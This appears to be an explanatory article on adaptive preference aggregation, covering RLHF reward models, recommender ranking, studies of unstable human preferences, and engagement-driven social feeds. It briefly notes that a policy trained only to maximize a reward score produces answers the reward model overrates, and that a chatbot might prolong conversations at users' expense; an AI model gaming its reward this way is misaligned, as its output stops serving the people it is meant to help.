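# Adaptive preference aggregation: aligning AI systems with people who disagree and change their minds

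## How AI systems learn from preferences, and what "adaptive" means

Adaptive preference aggregation is a group of methods for training AI systems on the choices of many people who disagree with one another and may change their minds. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from people who read several answers to a question and say which is better. Recommender systems, which pick the films, products or posts that a website shows each visitor, learn from what visitors click, watch and buy. Both kinds of system learn from preference comparisons, which are records that a person chose one of two outputs or items over the other. Training turns many of these records into one pattern of behaviour, so it has to resolve the conflicts between them in some way.

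An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns many people's preferences into one ranking, choice or probability distribution. In an election, the law specifies the rule. AI developers also use aggregation rules, but they seldom choose them deliberately. According to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026), conflicting preferences arise at many points in building an AI system, and developers usually combine them implicitly or not at all.

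### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

For language models, the standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a score to human comparisons and then trains a model to raise that score. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave the procedure its textbook form in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. At OpenAI, they turned GPT-3, which could continue a piece of text but often didn't do what its user asked, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. Before the three steps of RLHF itself, they hired about 40 contractors to write good answers by hand and trained GPT-3 to imitate them.

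The first step was to collect comparisons. A contractor read between four and nine answers to the same prompt (the user's question or instruction) and ranked them. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, so four answers yield six comparisons and nine yield 36. The rankings covered about 33,000 prompts.

Next, the team trained a reward model, a learned function that scores outputs by how much people are predicted to prefer them. It takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. To get from choices to numbers, they relied on the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring one output to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

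P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73%, because only the gap matters. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) derives the formula from an equivalent one, in which each answer has a positive strength p, whose logarithm is the score, and A wins with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)).

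Training infers the scores from people's choices. For each comparison, the reward model's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice the person made. With a gap of 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B. A choice of B also adjusts the scores nearly three times as strongly as a choice of A, in the opposite direction. When about 73 of every 100 choices go to A, the adjustments cancel and the gap stays at 1. A reward model that is flexible enough and has enough data therefore reproduces the proportions in its labels, at least for a single pair. With three or more answers, the formula limits which proportions the model can reproduce. If 73% of choices favour A over B and 73% favour B over C, the scores imply that 88% favour A over C, even if people's actual choices between A and C differ.

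The last step is policy training, in which the language model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to new prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Ouyang's team used 31,000 prompts for this step and no further human labels. They also penalized the policy for drifting from the starting model, since a policy trained only to maximize the score tends to produce answers that the reward model overrates.

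The strength of the penalty matters a good deal for anyone in a minority. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) states that if this step reaches its optimum, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and a larger β means a weaker penalty. Suppose two answers were equally likely before this step and their scores differ by 1. At β = 1, the policy gives the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, which happens to match the share of people who preferred it. At β = 5, it gives that answer more than 99% of the time. The answer preferred by the other 27% then appears less than 1% of the time, even though the reward model recorded their share correctly.

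Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. RLHF has since become one part of a longer process. Lambert places it between instruction training, which teaches a model the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons. Many use other AI models for part of the judging, though the leading companies do not publish how much. Developers still need somebody's preferences when answers cannot be checked for correctness, as with tone, tact or which of two poems is better, and people are most likely to disagree about these matters.

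### The same formula in recommender systems

Shopping websites rarely ask customers to compare two products, so *BPR* (Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues, 2012) infers comparisons from a log of the items each user has viewed, clicked or bought. Its method, Bayesian Personalized Ranking, assumes that the user prefers every item in their log to every item outside it. It infers no preference between two items that are both in the log or both outside it. If a customer has bought 10 of a shop's 1,000 products, a log of those purchases yields 9,900 comparisons.

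From there on the mathematics is familiar. The probability that user u prefers item i to item j is

P(u prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x(u,i) − x(u,j))))

which is the Bradley–Terry formula with one change: the score x belongs to a user and an item together. In the commonest version, each user and each item has a short list of numbers, and the score is the sum of the products of matching entries. A user with a high number in the place where horror films also have high numbers will see horror films near the top. The reward model in ordinary RLHF has no such slot for the person. It gives an answer one score, and that score holds for everybody.

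Comparisons inferred from clicks are weaker evidence than those made by paid labellers because, as Rendle and colleagues acknowledge, the unclicked items include both things the user dislikes and things the user has not yet come across. Still, the two fields face nearly the same problem. *Adaptive Preference Aggregation* (Heymann, 2025) compares Bayesian Personalized Ranking with RLHF and describes users and options in a way that covers both.

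### What pooled labels conceal

Fitting one reward model to everyone's comparisons makes sense if it does not matter who gave which label. Halpern and colleagues point out that this implies a shared answer to which output is better, with a dissenting label being a noisy measurement of that answer.

The assumption held fairly well for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four of them. The models predicted the left-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the groups they were trained on, so one contractor's labels were nearly as good as another's. But OpenAI had chosen these people with a screening test that included agreement with its own researchers, and most of them were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. A second set of labellers, who had not taken the test, preferred InstructGPT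 to GPT-3 at about the same rate. These results are reassuring about instruction-following, which almost everyone wants, but they provide little evidence about questions on which people hold opposed views. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have aligned the model to a particular group of labellers, who were following instructions from a particular group of researchers.

Even among these labellers, any two agreed only about 73% of the time, and their disagreements are hard to interpret. If 100 people each compared answers A and B once and 73 chose A, at least three quite different populations could have produced that count.

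In one of them, people differ. Seventy-three firmly prefer A, 27 firmly prefer B, and each would answer the same way tomorrow.

In another, all 100 people are alike but inconsistent. Each would pick A on roughly 73 occasions out of 100. A person's response instability is how often they answer the same question differently on different occasions.

Values may also have changed. In that case, the 27 votes for B date from January, when everyone preferred B, and the 73 votes for A date from December, when everyone had switched to A. Preference drift is a change over time in a person's preferences, or in how preferences are distributed across a population.

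A Bradley–Terry reward model fits the same reward gap of about 1 in all three cases, but the developer should respond to each differently. If people firmly disagree, the developer has to decide how much each view should count, or whether to give different users different answers. If people answer inconsistently, the developer should ask them again and average their answers. If everyone has moved from B to A, the developer should discard the outdated January labels. Mistaking firm disagreement for inconsistency leads the developer to average away a minority's view, and the opposite mistake leads them to build a separate model for people who answered more or less at random.

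Real datasets surely mix the three, and the usual way of collecting labels makes them hard to separate. To save money, OpenAI collected only one contractor's label for most of its comparisons. Without the same person's answer to the same question on another day, no analysis of the dataset can distinguish a labeller who disagrees with the others from one who was tired. There are reasons to expect instability and drift as well as disagreement. Lambert notes that the visual layout of the options influences which one people choose, that a labeller's preferences may shift over a long run of examples that training treats as independent, and that preferences keep changing with experience.

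### Three senses of "adaptive"

The word "adaptive" has three meanings in this literature, and authors do not always say which one they intend.

A system can adapt to a user's known features, such as past clicks, location or stated tastes, by giving different people different results. Bayesian Personalized Ranking does this, unlike RLHF with a single reward model.

A system can also adapt to comparisons as they arrive. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes offline RLHF, which works from a fixed dataset, from online RLHF, in which developers collect further comparisons adaptively. Collecting adaptively can save money, because developers can stop paying people to compare an answer that clearly loses to nearly every other. OpenAI's team could already do a coarse version of this by collecting new comparisons on their latest policy and repeating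 the last two steps, though in practice most of their data came from the earlier models.

Finally, a system can adapt to values that change over time. This differs from online learning, although both keep receiving new data. An online learner may treat each new comparison as evidence about a fixed target, in which case the millionth comparison hardly changes the estimate. A system that follows changing values has to discount or discard old comparisons.

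The two central methods use the word "adaptive" differently, and both are abbreviated to APA. Heymann's is "Adaptive Preference Aggregation", and Freedman's (2026) is a separate proposal from the paper *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*. Naming each after its mechanism is clearer, so Heymann's is called the neural urn method here and Freedman's the jury method.

The neural urn method adapts to the user's known features and to comparisons as they arrive. Heymann took an existing voting procedure, in which repeated pairwise choices change the balls in an urn, and replaced the urn with a neural network that takes the user's features as input. The method does not cover changing values, at least as Heymann sets it up, because users come from a fixed population with fixed features. It does not cover response instability either, because Heymann assumes that every user has a settled preference between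 any two options, and that answers look random only because the system cannot tell apart users who share the same features. In the example of the 100 people, this means assuming that they differ from one another.

The jury method adapts to changing values. Reward models of individual people vote on the language model's candidate answers, and the developer periodically adds models of newly recruited people to the pool. Freedman allows for people's inconsistent answers by applying the Bradley–Terry model to each person separately. Freedman leaves open whether values change because individuals change their minds or because new people replace old ones. The method does not tailor its output to the person who asks, because everyone receives the answer that wins the vote. It is also not online in the neural urn method's sense, because new comparisons come in periodic batches. Both methods have so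 far been tested only on simulated people.

### From preference data to a working system

A developer who wanted all three kinds of adaptation would have to combine parts of both methods and complete several steps in order.

The developer first has to determine whether people would give the same answers again, and which of their clicks and purchases express a preference at all. The developer then needs a representation of the users that is detailed enough to distinguish people who want different things, rather than averaging them together. The next step is to choose a rule for aggregating their preferences. A developer who skips this step still ends up using a rule, because a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to pooled labels in effect ranks outputs by their Borda score, the average share of people who prefer an output to a randomly drawn competitor.

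Once the developer has a rule, they have to apply it to live comparisons, train a model to match the result, and update the model as values change. They also have to watch for induced preference shift, a change in a user's preferences caused by the system that serves them. A recommender that shows someone mostly horror films will log mostly horror films, and may eventually make that person prefer them. The next round of comparisons would then partly measure the effect of the system's earlier recommendations.

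## Check whether people's answers are stable preferences

The simplest way to check whether an answer reflects a stable preference is to ask the same person the same question on another day. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) reports that many papers do not describe how people labelled the data, and that teams often judge the quality of labels by whether different labellers agree. But, as the paper points out, labellers who misread a vague instruction in the same way will agree and still be wrong.

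### Asking 404 people the same questions again

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a large test of whether people give the same answers when moral questions are repeated. They showed members of the public two imaginary patients and asked which should receive the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including the years of life a transplant would add, time on the waiting list, number of child dependents, past drinking and past violent crimes. Participants made 60 comparisons per session, in up to five sessions about two days apart. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. The team shuffled the order of the facts and swapped the patients' positions each time so that participants would not recognize the repeats.

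The design builds on *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), which had 30 participants in one experiment and 82 in another. The new study had 1,410 participants, of whom 1,227 passed the attention checks. The results cover the 404 of those who completed at least three sessions. People who drop out of a survey are probably less careful than people who stay, so the results may understate how much a typical labeller's answers change.

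For each repeated comparison, a person's response stability is

(times the person chose their usual answer) / (times the person saw the comparison)

and the remainder is their response instability. It averaged between 6% and 20%, depending on the comparison. It was lowest where seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient and much higher where the facts pulled both ways.

A rate of 20% is worse than it looks, because someone who chose between the patients by tossing a coin six times would depart from their more frequent choice only about 34% of the time. On the hardest comparisons, participants were therefore more than halfway to random. These were also, broadly, the comparisons on which participants disagreed most with one another, so an aggregation rule gets its least reliable data on the questions where the vote is closest.

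Keswani and colleagues also tested whether people had changed how they decide. For each participant and session, they fitted a simple statistical model to estimate how much weight the person gave to each fact. They compared the predictions of each person's models on 10,000 random pairs of patients. Agreement between a person's models fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12). They split the participants into four groups, using the median on both kinds of stability.

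| Repeated answers | Fitted weights | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few facts, and relied more and more on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Narrowed down in the same way, from a wider range of facts |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Went on using many facts |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most facts and kept changing their weights |

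The 153 people in the last row do not necessarily have changing values, because 60 answers are not many for estimating eight weights. A person with constant values who answers erratically will also produce weights that vary from session to session. The two kinds of stability had a correlation of 0.65.

Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability is more than random noise, because it was greater when a comparison was difficult for the person, when the person used many facts and, to a lesser extent, when they took longer to answer. This argument seems weak. Under the Bradley–Terry model, random variation also reverses close choices more often than easy ones. And the team inferred both difficulty and the number of facts used from the person's own answers, so anyone who answers erratically will tend to appear to find the choices hard and to use many facts.

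Their prediction tests are more informative. They trained a separate small neural network on each person's answers, using the Bradley–Terry formula, and tested it on answers they had held back. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on half of everybody's answers pooled together. GPT-2 made more errors than the individual networks in all four groups, so its smaller gap of 5 percentage points is little reason to prefer pooling.

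The models' prediction errors also grew over time, which random noise cannot explain. If a person's values stay the same and only their answers fluctuate, a model trained on Monday should predict those answers as well the following Monday as it did on Tuesday. Keswani and colleagues trained networks on one session and tested them on later ones. For the least stable group, errors rose significantly over time for networks trained on sessions one, three and four, and the rise for session two just missed significance. In their regression for session one (taking its logarithms as natural), this group's error rate rises from about 24% to about 31% after 240 further comparisons, while the most stable group's rises from 14% to about 17%. So some people's way of deciding changed within about eight days, although we cannot tell from their choices alone whether they had thought harder or got tired.

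### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

*Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem of unstable answers to the political scientist Philip Converse, who in 1964 compared the answers that the same people had given to the same policy questions at different times. For many respondents, on many issues, the correlation was close to zero. Converse concluded that they had no opinion and had answered anyway, and he called their answers non-attitudes. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey greatly changes the distribution of answers.

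The psychologist Paul Slovic described a different problem in 1995. People often construct a preference when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind, and a slightly different question brings up different ones. They may choose A over B in a direct comparison but give B the higher rating. They also react differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate". Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference contains information about the person. In the political scientist John Zaller's model, each person carries a mixture of considerations about a topic, and each answer is a sample from that mixture. On that view, asking several times and averaging the answers gives a better estimate of the balance of a person's considerations. If the person has no opinion, the answers are random and averaging them doesn't reveal a preference.

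Ghafouri and colleagues add two categories. A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the task, such as when a labeller does not read the answer or uses the scale backwards. Genuine preference is what remains, and they would expect it to hold across time and wording, fit the person's related views and predict what the person does.

They propose four checks on consistency: repeat an item later, reword it, change the order of presentation, and compare a person's answers across items that involve the same value. Consistency checks can't detect when people mean different things by the same word. If one labeller takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can answer consistently, and their disagreement will look like a conflict of values when they may just be defining the word differently. To find that out, somebody has to interview the labellers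 or test statistically whether an item works differently in different groups.

### What the checks found in AI datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues applied their scheme to PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot answers on a scale from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases where one person had rated the same model's answer to the same prompt more than once, with identical wording but scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes (57%), 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored a standard reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps finding it balanced one time and evasive the other.

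The 57% is a share of 44 cases that the team selected for being inconsistent, so, as the team acknowledges, it can't be used to estimate how many ratings in PRISM are non-attitudes. The classification also depends on the team's judgments about content, because they called a case a non-attitude when they could not think of any preference someone might plausibly hold about the exchange. Their finding that all 18 cases involving greetings and similar pleasantries were non-attitudes mostly follows from that rule.

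It is unclear how common inconsistency is in PRISM overall. In the main analysis, 136 pairs of ratings were inconsistent, about 20% of the pairs compared. In an appendix that uses a far larger pool, the figure is 55%. Only 65 of the 136 pairs were ratings of the same answer. In the others, people may have liked one answer better than the other.

The second dataset came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of prompts that make the same request in different words, and found three. In 47 of 281 cases (16.7%), a person's two ratings were more than 30 points apart. The rate was 5% for two innocuous questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives and 24% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls,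 which one person rated 100 and 0. In four other pairs, where one prompt was plainly worse, people rated the milder prompt at least 15 points more harmful 8% of the time.

A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and it is debatable whether the two reactor prompts are. One mentions "ignoring alarms" and the other mentions suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms. People rated the alarms version 15 points more harmful on average. Whether this gap is a framing effect or a fair response to different wording, it is a bigger problem for training than one person's inconsistency, because averaging over more raters will not remove it.

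Ghafouri and colleagues then estimated how inconsistent annotators affect a vote. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful than the other half, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the mean by about half that, six or seven points. The team also drew groups of five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. According to the main text, filtering out the inconsistent annotators flipped 18.6% of these verdicts. In the appendix, 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) flip when only consistent annotators vote, and 11 flip when only inconsistent ones vote. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two.

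A larger difficulty is that the team measured inconsistency here by comparing the spread of a person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy, with the spread in random selections of the same person's ratings. Li and colleagues had written prompts that range from harmless to dangerous, so a person who distinguishes carefully between mild and severe requests on one theme can be classed as inconsistent. The flipped verdicts are good evidence that the choice of annotators matters, but only weak evidence that people's preferences are unstable.

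Other datasets suggest that stability varies a great deal with the task. For *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six annotators rated some of the same images again after five months. Their new scores had a correlation of 0.79 with their old ones, compared with about 0.67 between different annotators, so a good part of the apparent disagreement between people also appeared when one person rated the same image twice. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two chatbot answers were, and none of their repeat ratings moved by more than one point on a five-point scale, even with the answers in reverse order. Yet they agreed only modestly with each other, at 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They seem to have had stable but different ideas of similarity, though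 allowing a one-point change on a five-point scale makes this a lenient test of stability.

### The accuracy ceiling

Repeat-question tests also show how well any model could predict a person's answers. Suppose someone gives their usual answer to a question 90% of the time, independently on each occasion. Two of their answers match if both are the usual one (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are the unusual one (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so they agree with themselves on 82% of repeats. The best fixed prediction is their usual answer, which will be right 90% of the time, and more data or computing power can't raise that.

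A developer observes the 82% and wants to know the 90%. If p is the chance of the usual answer and a is the rate of agreement on repeats, then

a = p² + (1 − p)²

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

Putting in a = 0.82 gives p = 0.9, assuming the person is equally consistent on every question. At the other extreme, they might be certain about 64% of the questions and toss a coin on the remaining 36%. They would still agree with themselves 82% of the time (0.64 + 0.18), but the best predictor would be right on only 82% of answers. So when repeated answers agree 82% of the time, the highest accuracy a predictor can reach is between 82% and 90%, depending on how the inconsistency is spread across questions. Labellers who remember their earlier answers will push this estimate up.

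The same arithmetic applies to the labels used to train InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. On such data, a model that gives everybody the same prediction has a maximum accuracy somewhere between 73% and 84%, so OpenAI's reward model, at 72%, was closer to the limit than it looks. But we can't tell from the agreement rate alone how much a personalized model would gain. If the labellers had stable preferences that differed, a model given each labeller's identity could in principle reach 100%, but if they all had the same preferences and answered inconsistently, it would gain nothing.

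### Reasons not to throw inconsistent answers away

Many economists and psychologists would say that a person with a moderate preference will answer inconsistently. In random-utility models, such as Bradley–Terry, an option's value to a person is a fixed amount plus a random amount that varies from one occasion to the next. If a person picks A over B 90% of the time, the gap between the two scores is 2.2, and if they pick it 60% of the time, the gap is 0.4. Repeated answers therefore show how strongly the person feels, which a single answer cannot do. The model also handles non-attitudes correctly, since a person with no preference picks A half the time and gets a gap of zero. Collecting these labels wastes money but does not bias the reward model.

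This holds as long as the variation is random. If people with no opinion tend to pick the longer answer, the reward model will learn to reward length. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that developers could extend their noise models to cover such effects, but argue that the effects are systematic and someone has to measure them first. So the dispute is partly empirical. If answers change mainly on close calls, and are about equally likely to change in either direction when the wording or order changes, the random-utility account is good enough.

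Noise can also change the winner of a vote when some people's answers are noisier than others'. Suppose 55 of 100 people prefer A but vote for B 20% of the time, while the other 45 prefer B but vote for A 2% of the time. On average, A gets 44 votes from its own side and about one from the other, so it loses 45 to 55. Equal noise on both sides would have narrowed A's lead without reversing it.

Correcting for this by filtering out the less consistent people has a drawback. In the kidney study, the most consistent participants were those who used the fewest facts. A developer who kept only them would keep people who decide by something close to a single rule and lose many who tried to weigh everything. Keswani and colleagues suggest that some of the unstable participants may not have formed their views yet, and that the right response is to show them more cases and wait. Filtering by consistency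 would exclude these people while they were still making up their minds. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and personality hardly predict who is inconsistent as they define it, so filtering may not exclude any particular demographic group. It can still change the outcome, as the 13-point gap between their two halves suggests. They also leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

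Someone forced to choose between two acceptable answers may well pick a different one next week without having changed any opinion. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark each of three chatbot answers to a prompt as acceptable or not. Three people judged each prompt. For 85 of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted at least two of the answers.

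### A procedure for checking answers

The following steps draw largely on the guidelines of Ghafouri and colleagues. The steps apply to ratings and comparisons that a developer asks for, but clicks and viewing time need other checks.

1. Repeat 5% to 8% of each person's questions, chosen at random from every type of content. Put the repeats in a later session, or at least 20 questions after the original, and swap the positions of the two answers. In the paper's example, five people each label 2,000 items at $0.50 apiece, and repeating 5% adds $250 to a bill of $5,000. It is unwise to go much further in routine work, because, as *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns, longer tasks make people careless and tired, and that produces some of the inconsistency the test is supposed to measure.

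2. Let people say that they have no preference, that they cannot judge, or that both answers are acceptable. This catches many non-attitudes before they get into the data. Greetings and thanks can come out of the comparison set altogether.

3. Write a second version of 10% to 15% of the questions, with different wording and the same meaning, and have more than one person confirm that the meaning is the same. Give the two versions to different people at random, or to the same people some days apart. If the average answer moves, the fault is in the question.

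4. Calculate how often repeats agree, first for each type of question and then for each person, and convert the result into an accuracy ceiling. Individual figures are rough. Someone whose true rate is 82% could easily match anywhere from 13 to 19 times out of 20, so 20 repeats may expose a person who answers at random but cannot rank the others.

5. Show people some of the answers they changed and ask for their reasons. The annotators in *VariErr NLI* (2024), who had labelled whether one sentence follows from another, went back over their own labels and explanations and rejected a number of them as mistakes. Real differences survived: the 500 items still had an average of 1.5 accepted labels each.

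6. Match the remedy to the cause. Correct the slips, rewrite the questions that depend on wording, and define words that people understand differently. Where someone has a weak or mixed preference, ask again and keep the proportions. Exclude a person only if their answers are close to random on questions where most people are steady.

7. Run the aggregation with and without the unstable answers. If the same option wins, the instability matters little for that decision. If the winner changes, report both results, since the choice of whom to count has decided the outcome.

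8. Bring some questions back after several months and compare the result with the short-term repeats. If people agree with themselves 82% of the time after a day and 70% after half a year, the additional 12 points are probably preference drift, and the developer then has to decide whether to follow the earlier or the later values.

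## Decide which user behaviour counts as a preference

Repeating a question shows whether someone's answer is stable, but the behaviour that recommender systems learn from can be consistent and still misleading. Someone who watches celebrity gossip for 20 minutes every evening might say that they want to see less of it. Researchers distinguish revealed preferences, inferred from what people do, from stated preferences, which people express when asked. A developer has to decide which to use before aggregating preferences.

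### What clicks, viewing time and return visits measure

A click measures whether a title or picture made someone curious. People click before they have seen the item, so a misleading headline can get as many clicks as an honest one. Viewing time measures how long an item held someone's attention after they opened it. In 2012 YouTube moved from maximizing clicks to maximizing a mixture of clicks and viewing time. Clicks fell at first, but retention (how many people keep coming back) rose in the long run. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) recount this in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, which grew out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms.

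Viewing time is also an imperfect measure of preference. A two-minute video that helps someone fix a leaking tap is worth more than a ten-minute one that doesn't, and people often keep watching things they dislike. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, wrote in 2018 that posts get more engagement the closer they come to breaking the site's rules, even from people who say afterwards that they didn't like them.

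Return visits are closer to a considered judgment, because coming back is a new decision, but they take a long time to measure. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer penalties for clickbait and other low-quality posts. After a month these users were more active than others (they saw about 0.4% more posts), but after two years they were less active. Platforms typically test a change for one or two weeks before launching it, which is too short to detect such a reversal. Developers also can't easily tell which item brought someone back, or whether they came back out of habit.

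### A model of inconsistent preferences

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyzes what happens when people spend the most time on things they value less. In its model, a person's slow, deliberate thinking ("System 2" in psychology) decides whether to open an item, and their fast, impulsive thinking ("System 1") decides how long to stay. The benefit the user gets from opening an item doesn't depend on how long they stay. The algorithm maximizes total viewing time, but it infers what kind of user it is serving only from which items they open or skip.

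Suppose a user's feed can contain two kinds of video:

| Item | Average viewing time once opened | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Gossip clip | 20 minutes | 3 |
| Language lesson | 8 minutes | 4 |

If the user opens everything, they watch a gossip clip for 20 minutes and a lesson for 8, so the algorithm ranks gossip first even though the user values it less. A developer who turned these viewing times into preference comparisons would record a preference for gossip nearly every time, and collecting more data would only make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

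The user can change the ranking by skipping more than 60% of the gossip clips in their feed. If they open a fraction f of the clips, the average clip yields 20f minutes, which falls below 8 when f is less than 0.4.

Skipping has a price, because the user gives up a benefit of 3 each time. Assume that most other users really do prefer gossip, so the algorithm starts everyone on it. In the model, people who prefer gossip never skip it. A single skip therefore identifies a user who wants lessons, and the algorithm switches to them. Let γ be the weight that the user puts on the next item relative to the current one, so that the item after next counts for γ², and so on. The two strategies are then worth

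always opening gossip: 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3 / (1 − γ)

skipping once, then watching lessons: 0 + 4γ + 4γ² + … = 4γ / (1 − γ)

Skipping pays if 4γ is more than 3, which means that γ must be above 0.75. Shirali measures foresight by an effective horizon, 1 / (1 − γ), which is roughly the number of items that the user takes into account. Here it has to exceed 4. In general, if the tempting item is worth r(a) and the better one r(b), the horizon has to exceed

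r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

This threshold is the paper's main result. Users above it lose only a fixed amount while they steer the feed, whereas users below it keep opening the tempting items, and their loss grows for as long as the session lasts. If gossip were worth 3.9 to the user instead of 3, the threshold would rise from 4 to 40, but a user who gave in would lose only 0.1 per item.

A "not interested" button makes steering easier. Suppose pressing it costs the user 0.2 in effort. The press alone reveals what they want, so they can go on opening just under 40% of the gossip while they signal. The threshold drops to

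(4 − 3 × 0.4 + 0.2) / (4 − 3) = 3

Shirali assumes that people know in advance how much they will value each item, and that the algorithm already knows how each type of user behaves. Real users know less about what they will value. Commercial feeds also learn from viewing time, which the deliberate part of the user cannot control in this model, so steering a real feed is probably harder. The same reasoning applies to chatbots. A therapy chatbot that keeps offering reassurance may prolong conversations while delaying people's progress.

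### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's engagement-ranked feed with its users' stated preferences. Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replies and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their feed. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. They showed people both sets in random order and asked, for every tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

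Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers vary). Among political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's political tweets expressed much more anger (0.75 standard deviations), and its selections left readers with a worse opinion of the other political side.

Cunningham and colleagues cite research on a group of users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016. These users saw about 38% fewer tweets a day, so people evidently used the engagement-ranked feed far more, even though they said its contents were barely better. A chronological feed uses no information about a person's tastes beyond whom they follow, so a gain of 0.06 over it is small for an elaborate ranking system. But the algorithm did worse than the chronological feed only on politics,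 which is a reason to treat engagement with political posts differently rather than discard all engagement data. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a study of 715 American users, attributes the mismatch between people's values and their feeds to tensions in what they engage with.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored each person's roughly 20 tweets as 1 (wanted), 0 (indifferent) or −1 (unwanted) and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents stayed about as common. When the team broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, attacks on opponents became much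 rarer and the feed no longer favoured the reader's own side. Because the simulation had so few tweets to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, it can't show what a platform could do with its full supply of tweets.

### Experiments that changed people's feeds

People in that study rated single tweets in one sitting. Other researchers have changed what people saw over weeks or months, and measured both how those people behaved and what they thought of the result.

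Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports on an experiment by William Brady and colleagues, who gave 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. The feed ranked by predicted engagement contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. The third feed gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. After the election, its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. The engagement feed made no significant difference to how much people posted, liked or shared, so a developer who tracked only those actions would have missed the difference in enjoyment.

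In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report a larger trial on Facebook, Reddit and X. Over six months, 9,386 people saw either the platforms' usual rankings or one of five alternatives that promoted constructive posts, reliable news or views that cut across party lines. On average, the alternatives reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, and increased time on X by 0.32 minutes. People's reports of their experiences on social media got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations, so the extra time on X is no evidence that people were happier with their feeds. Two rankings accounted for most of the decline, one that inserted news and one that showed posts contradicting party stereotypes. The researchers had chosen the rankings for their social effects, not because users had asked for them, and hostility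 between the parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations.

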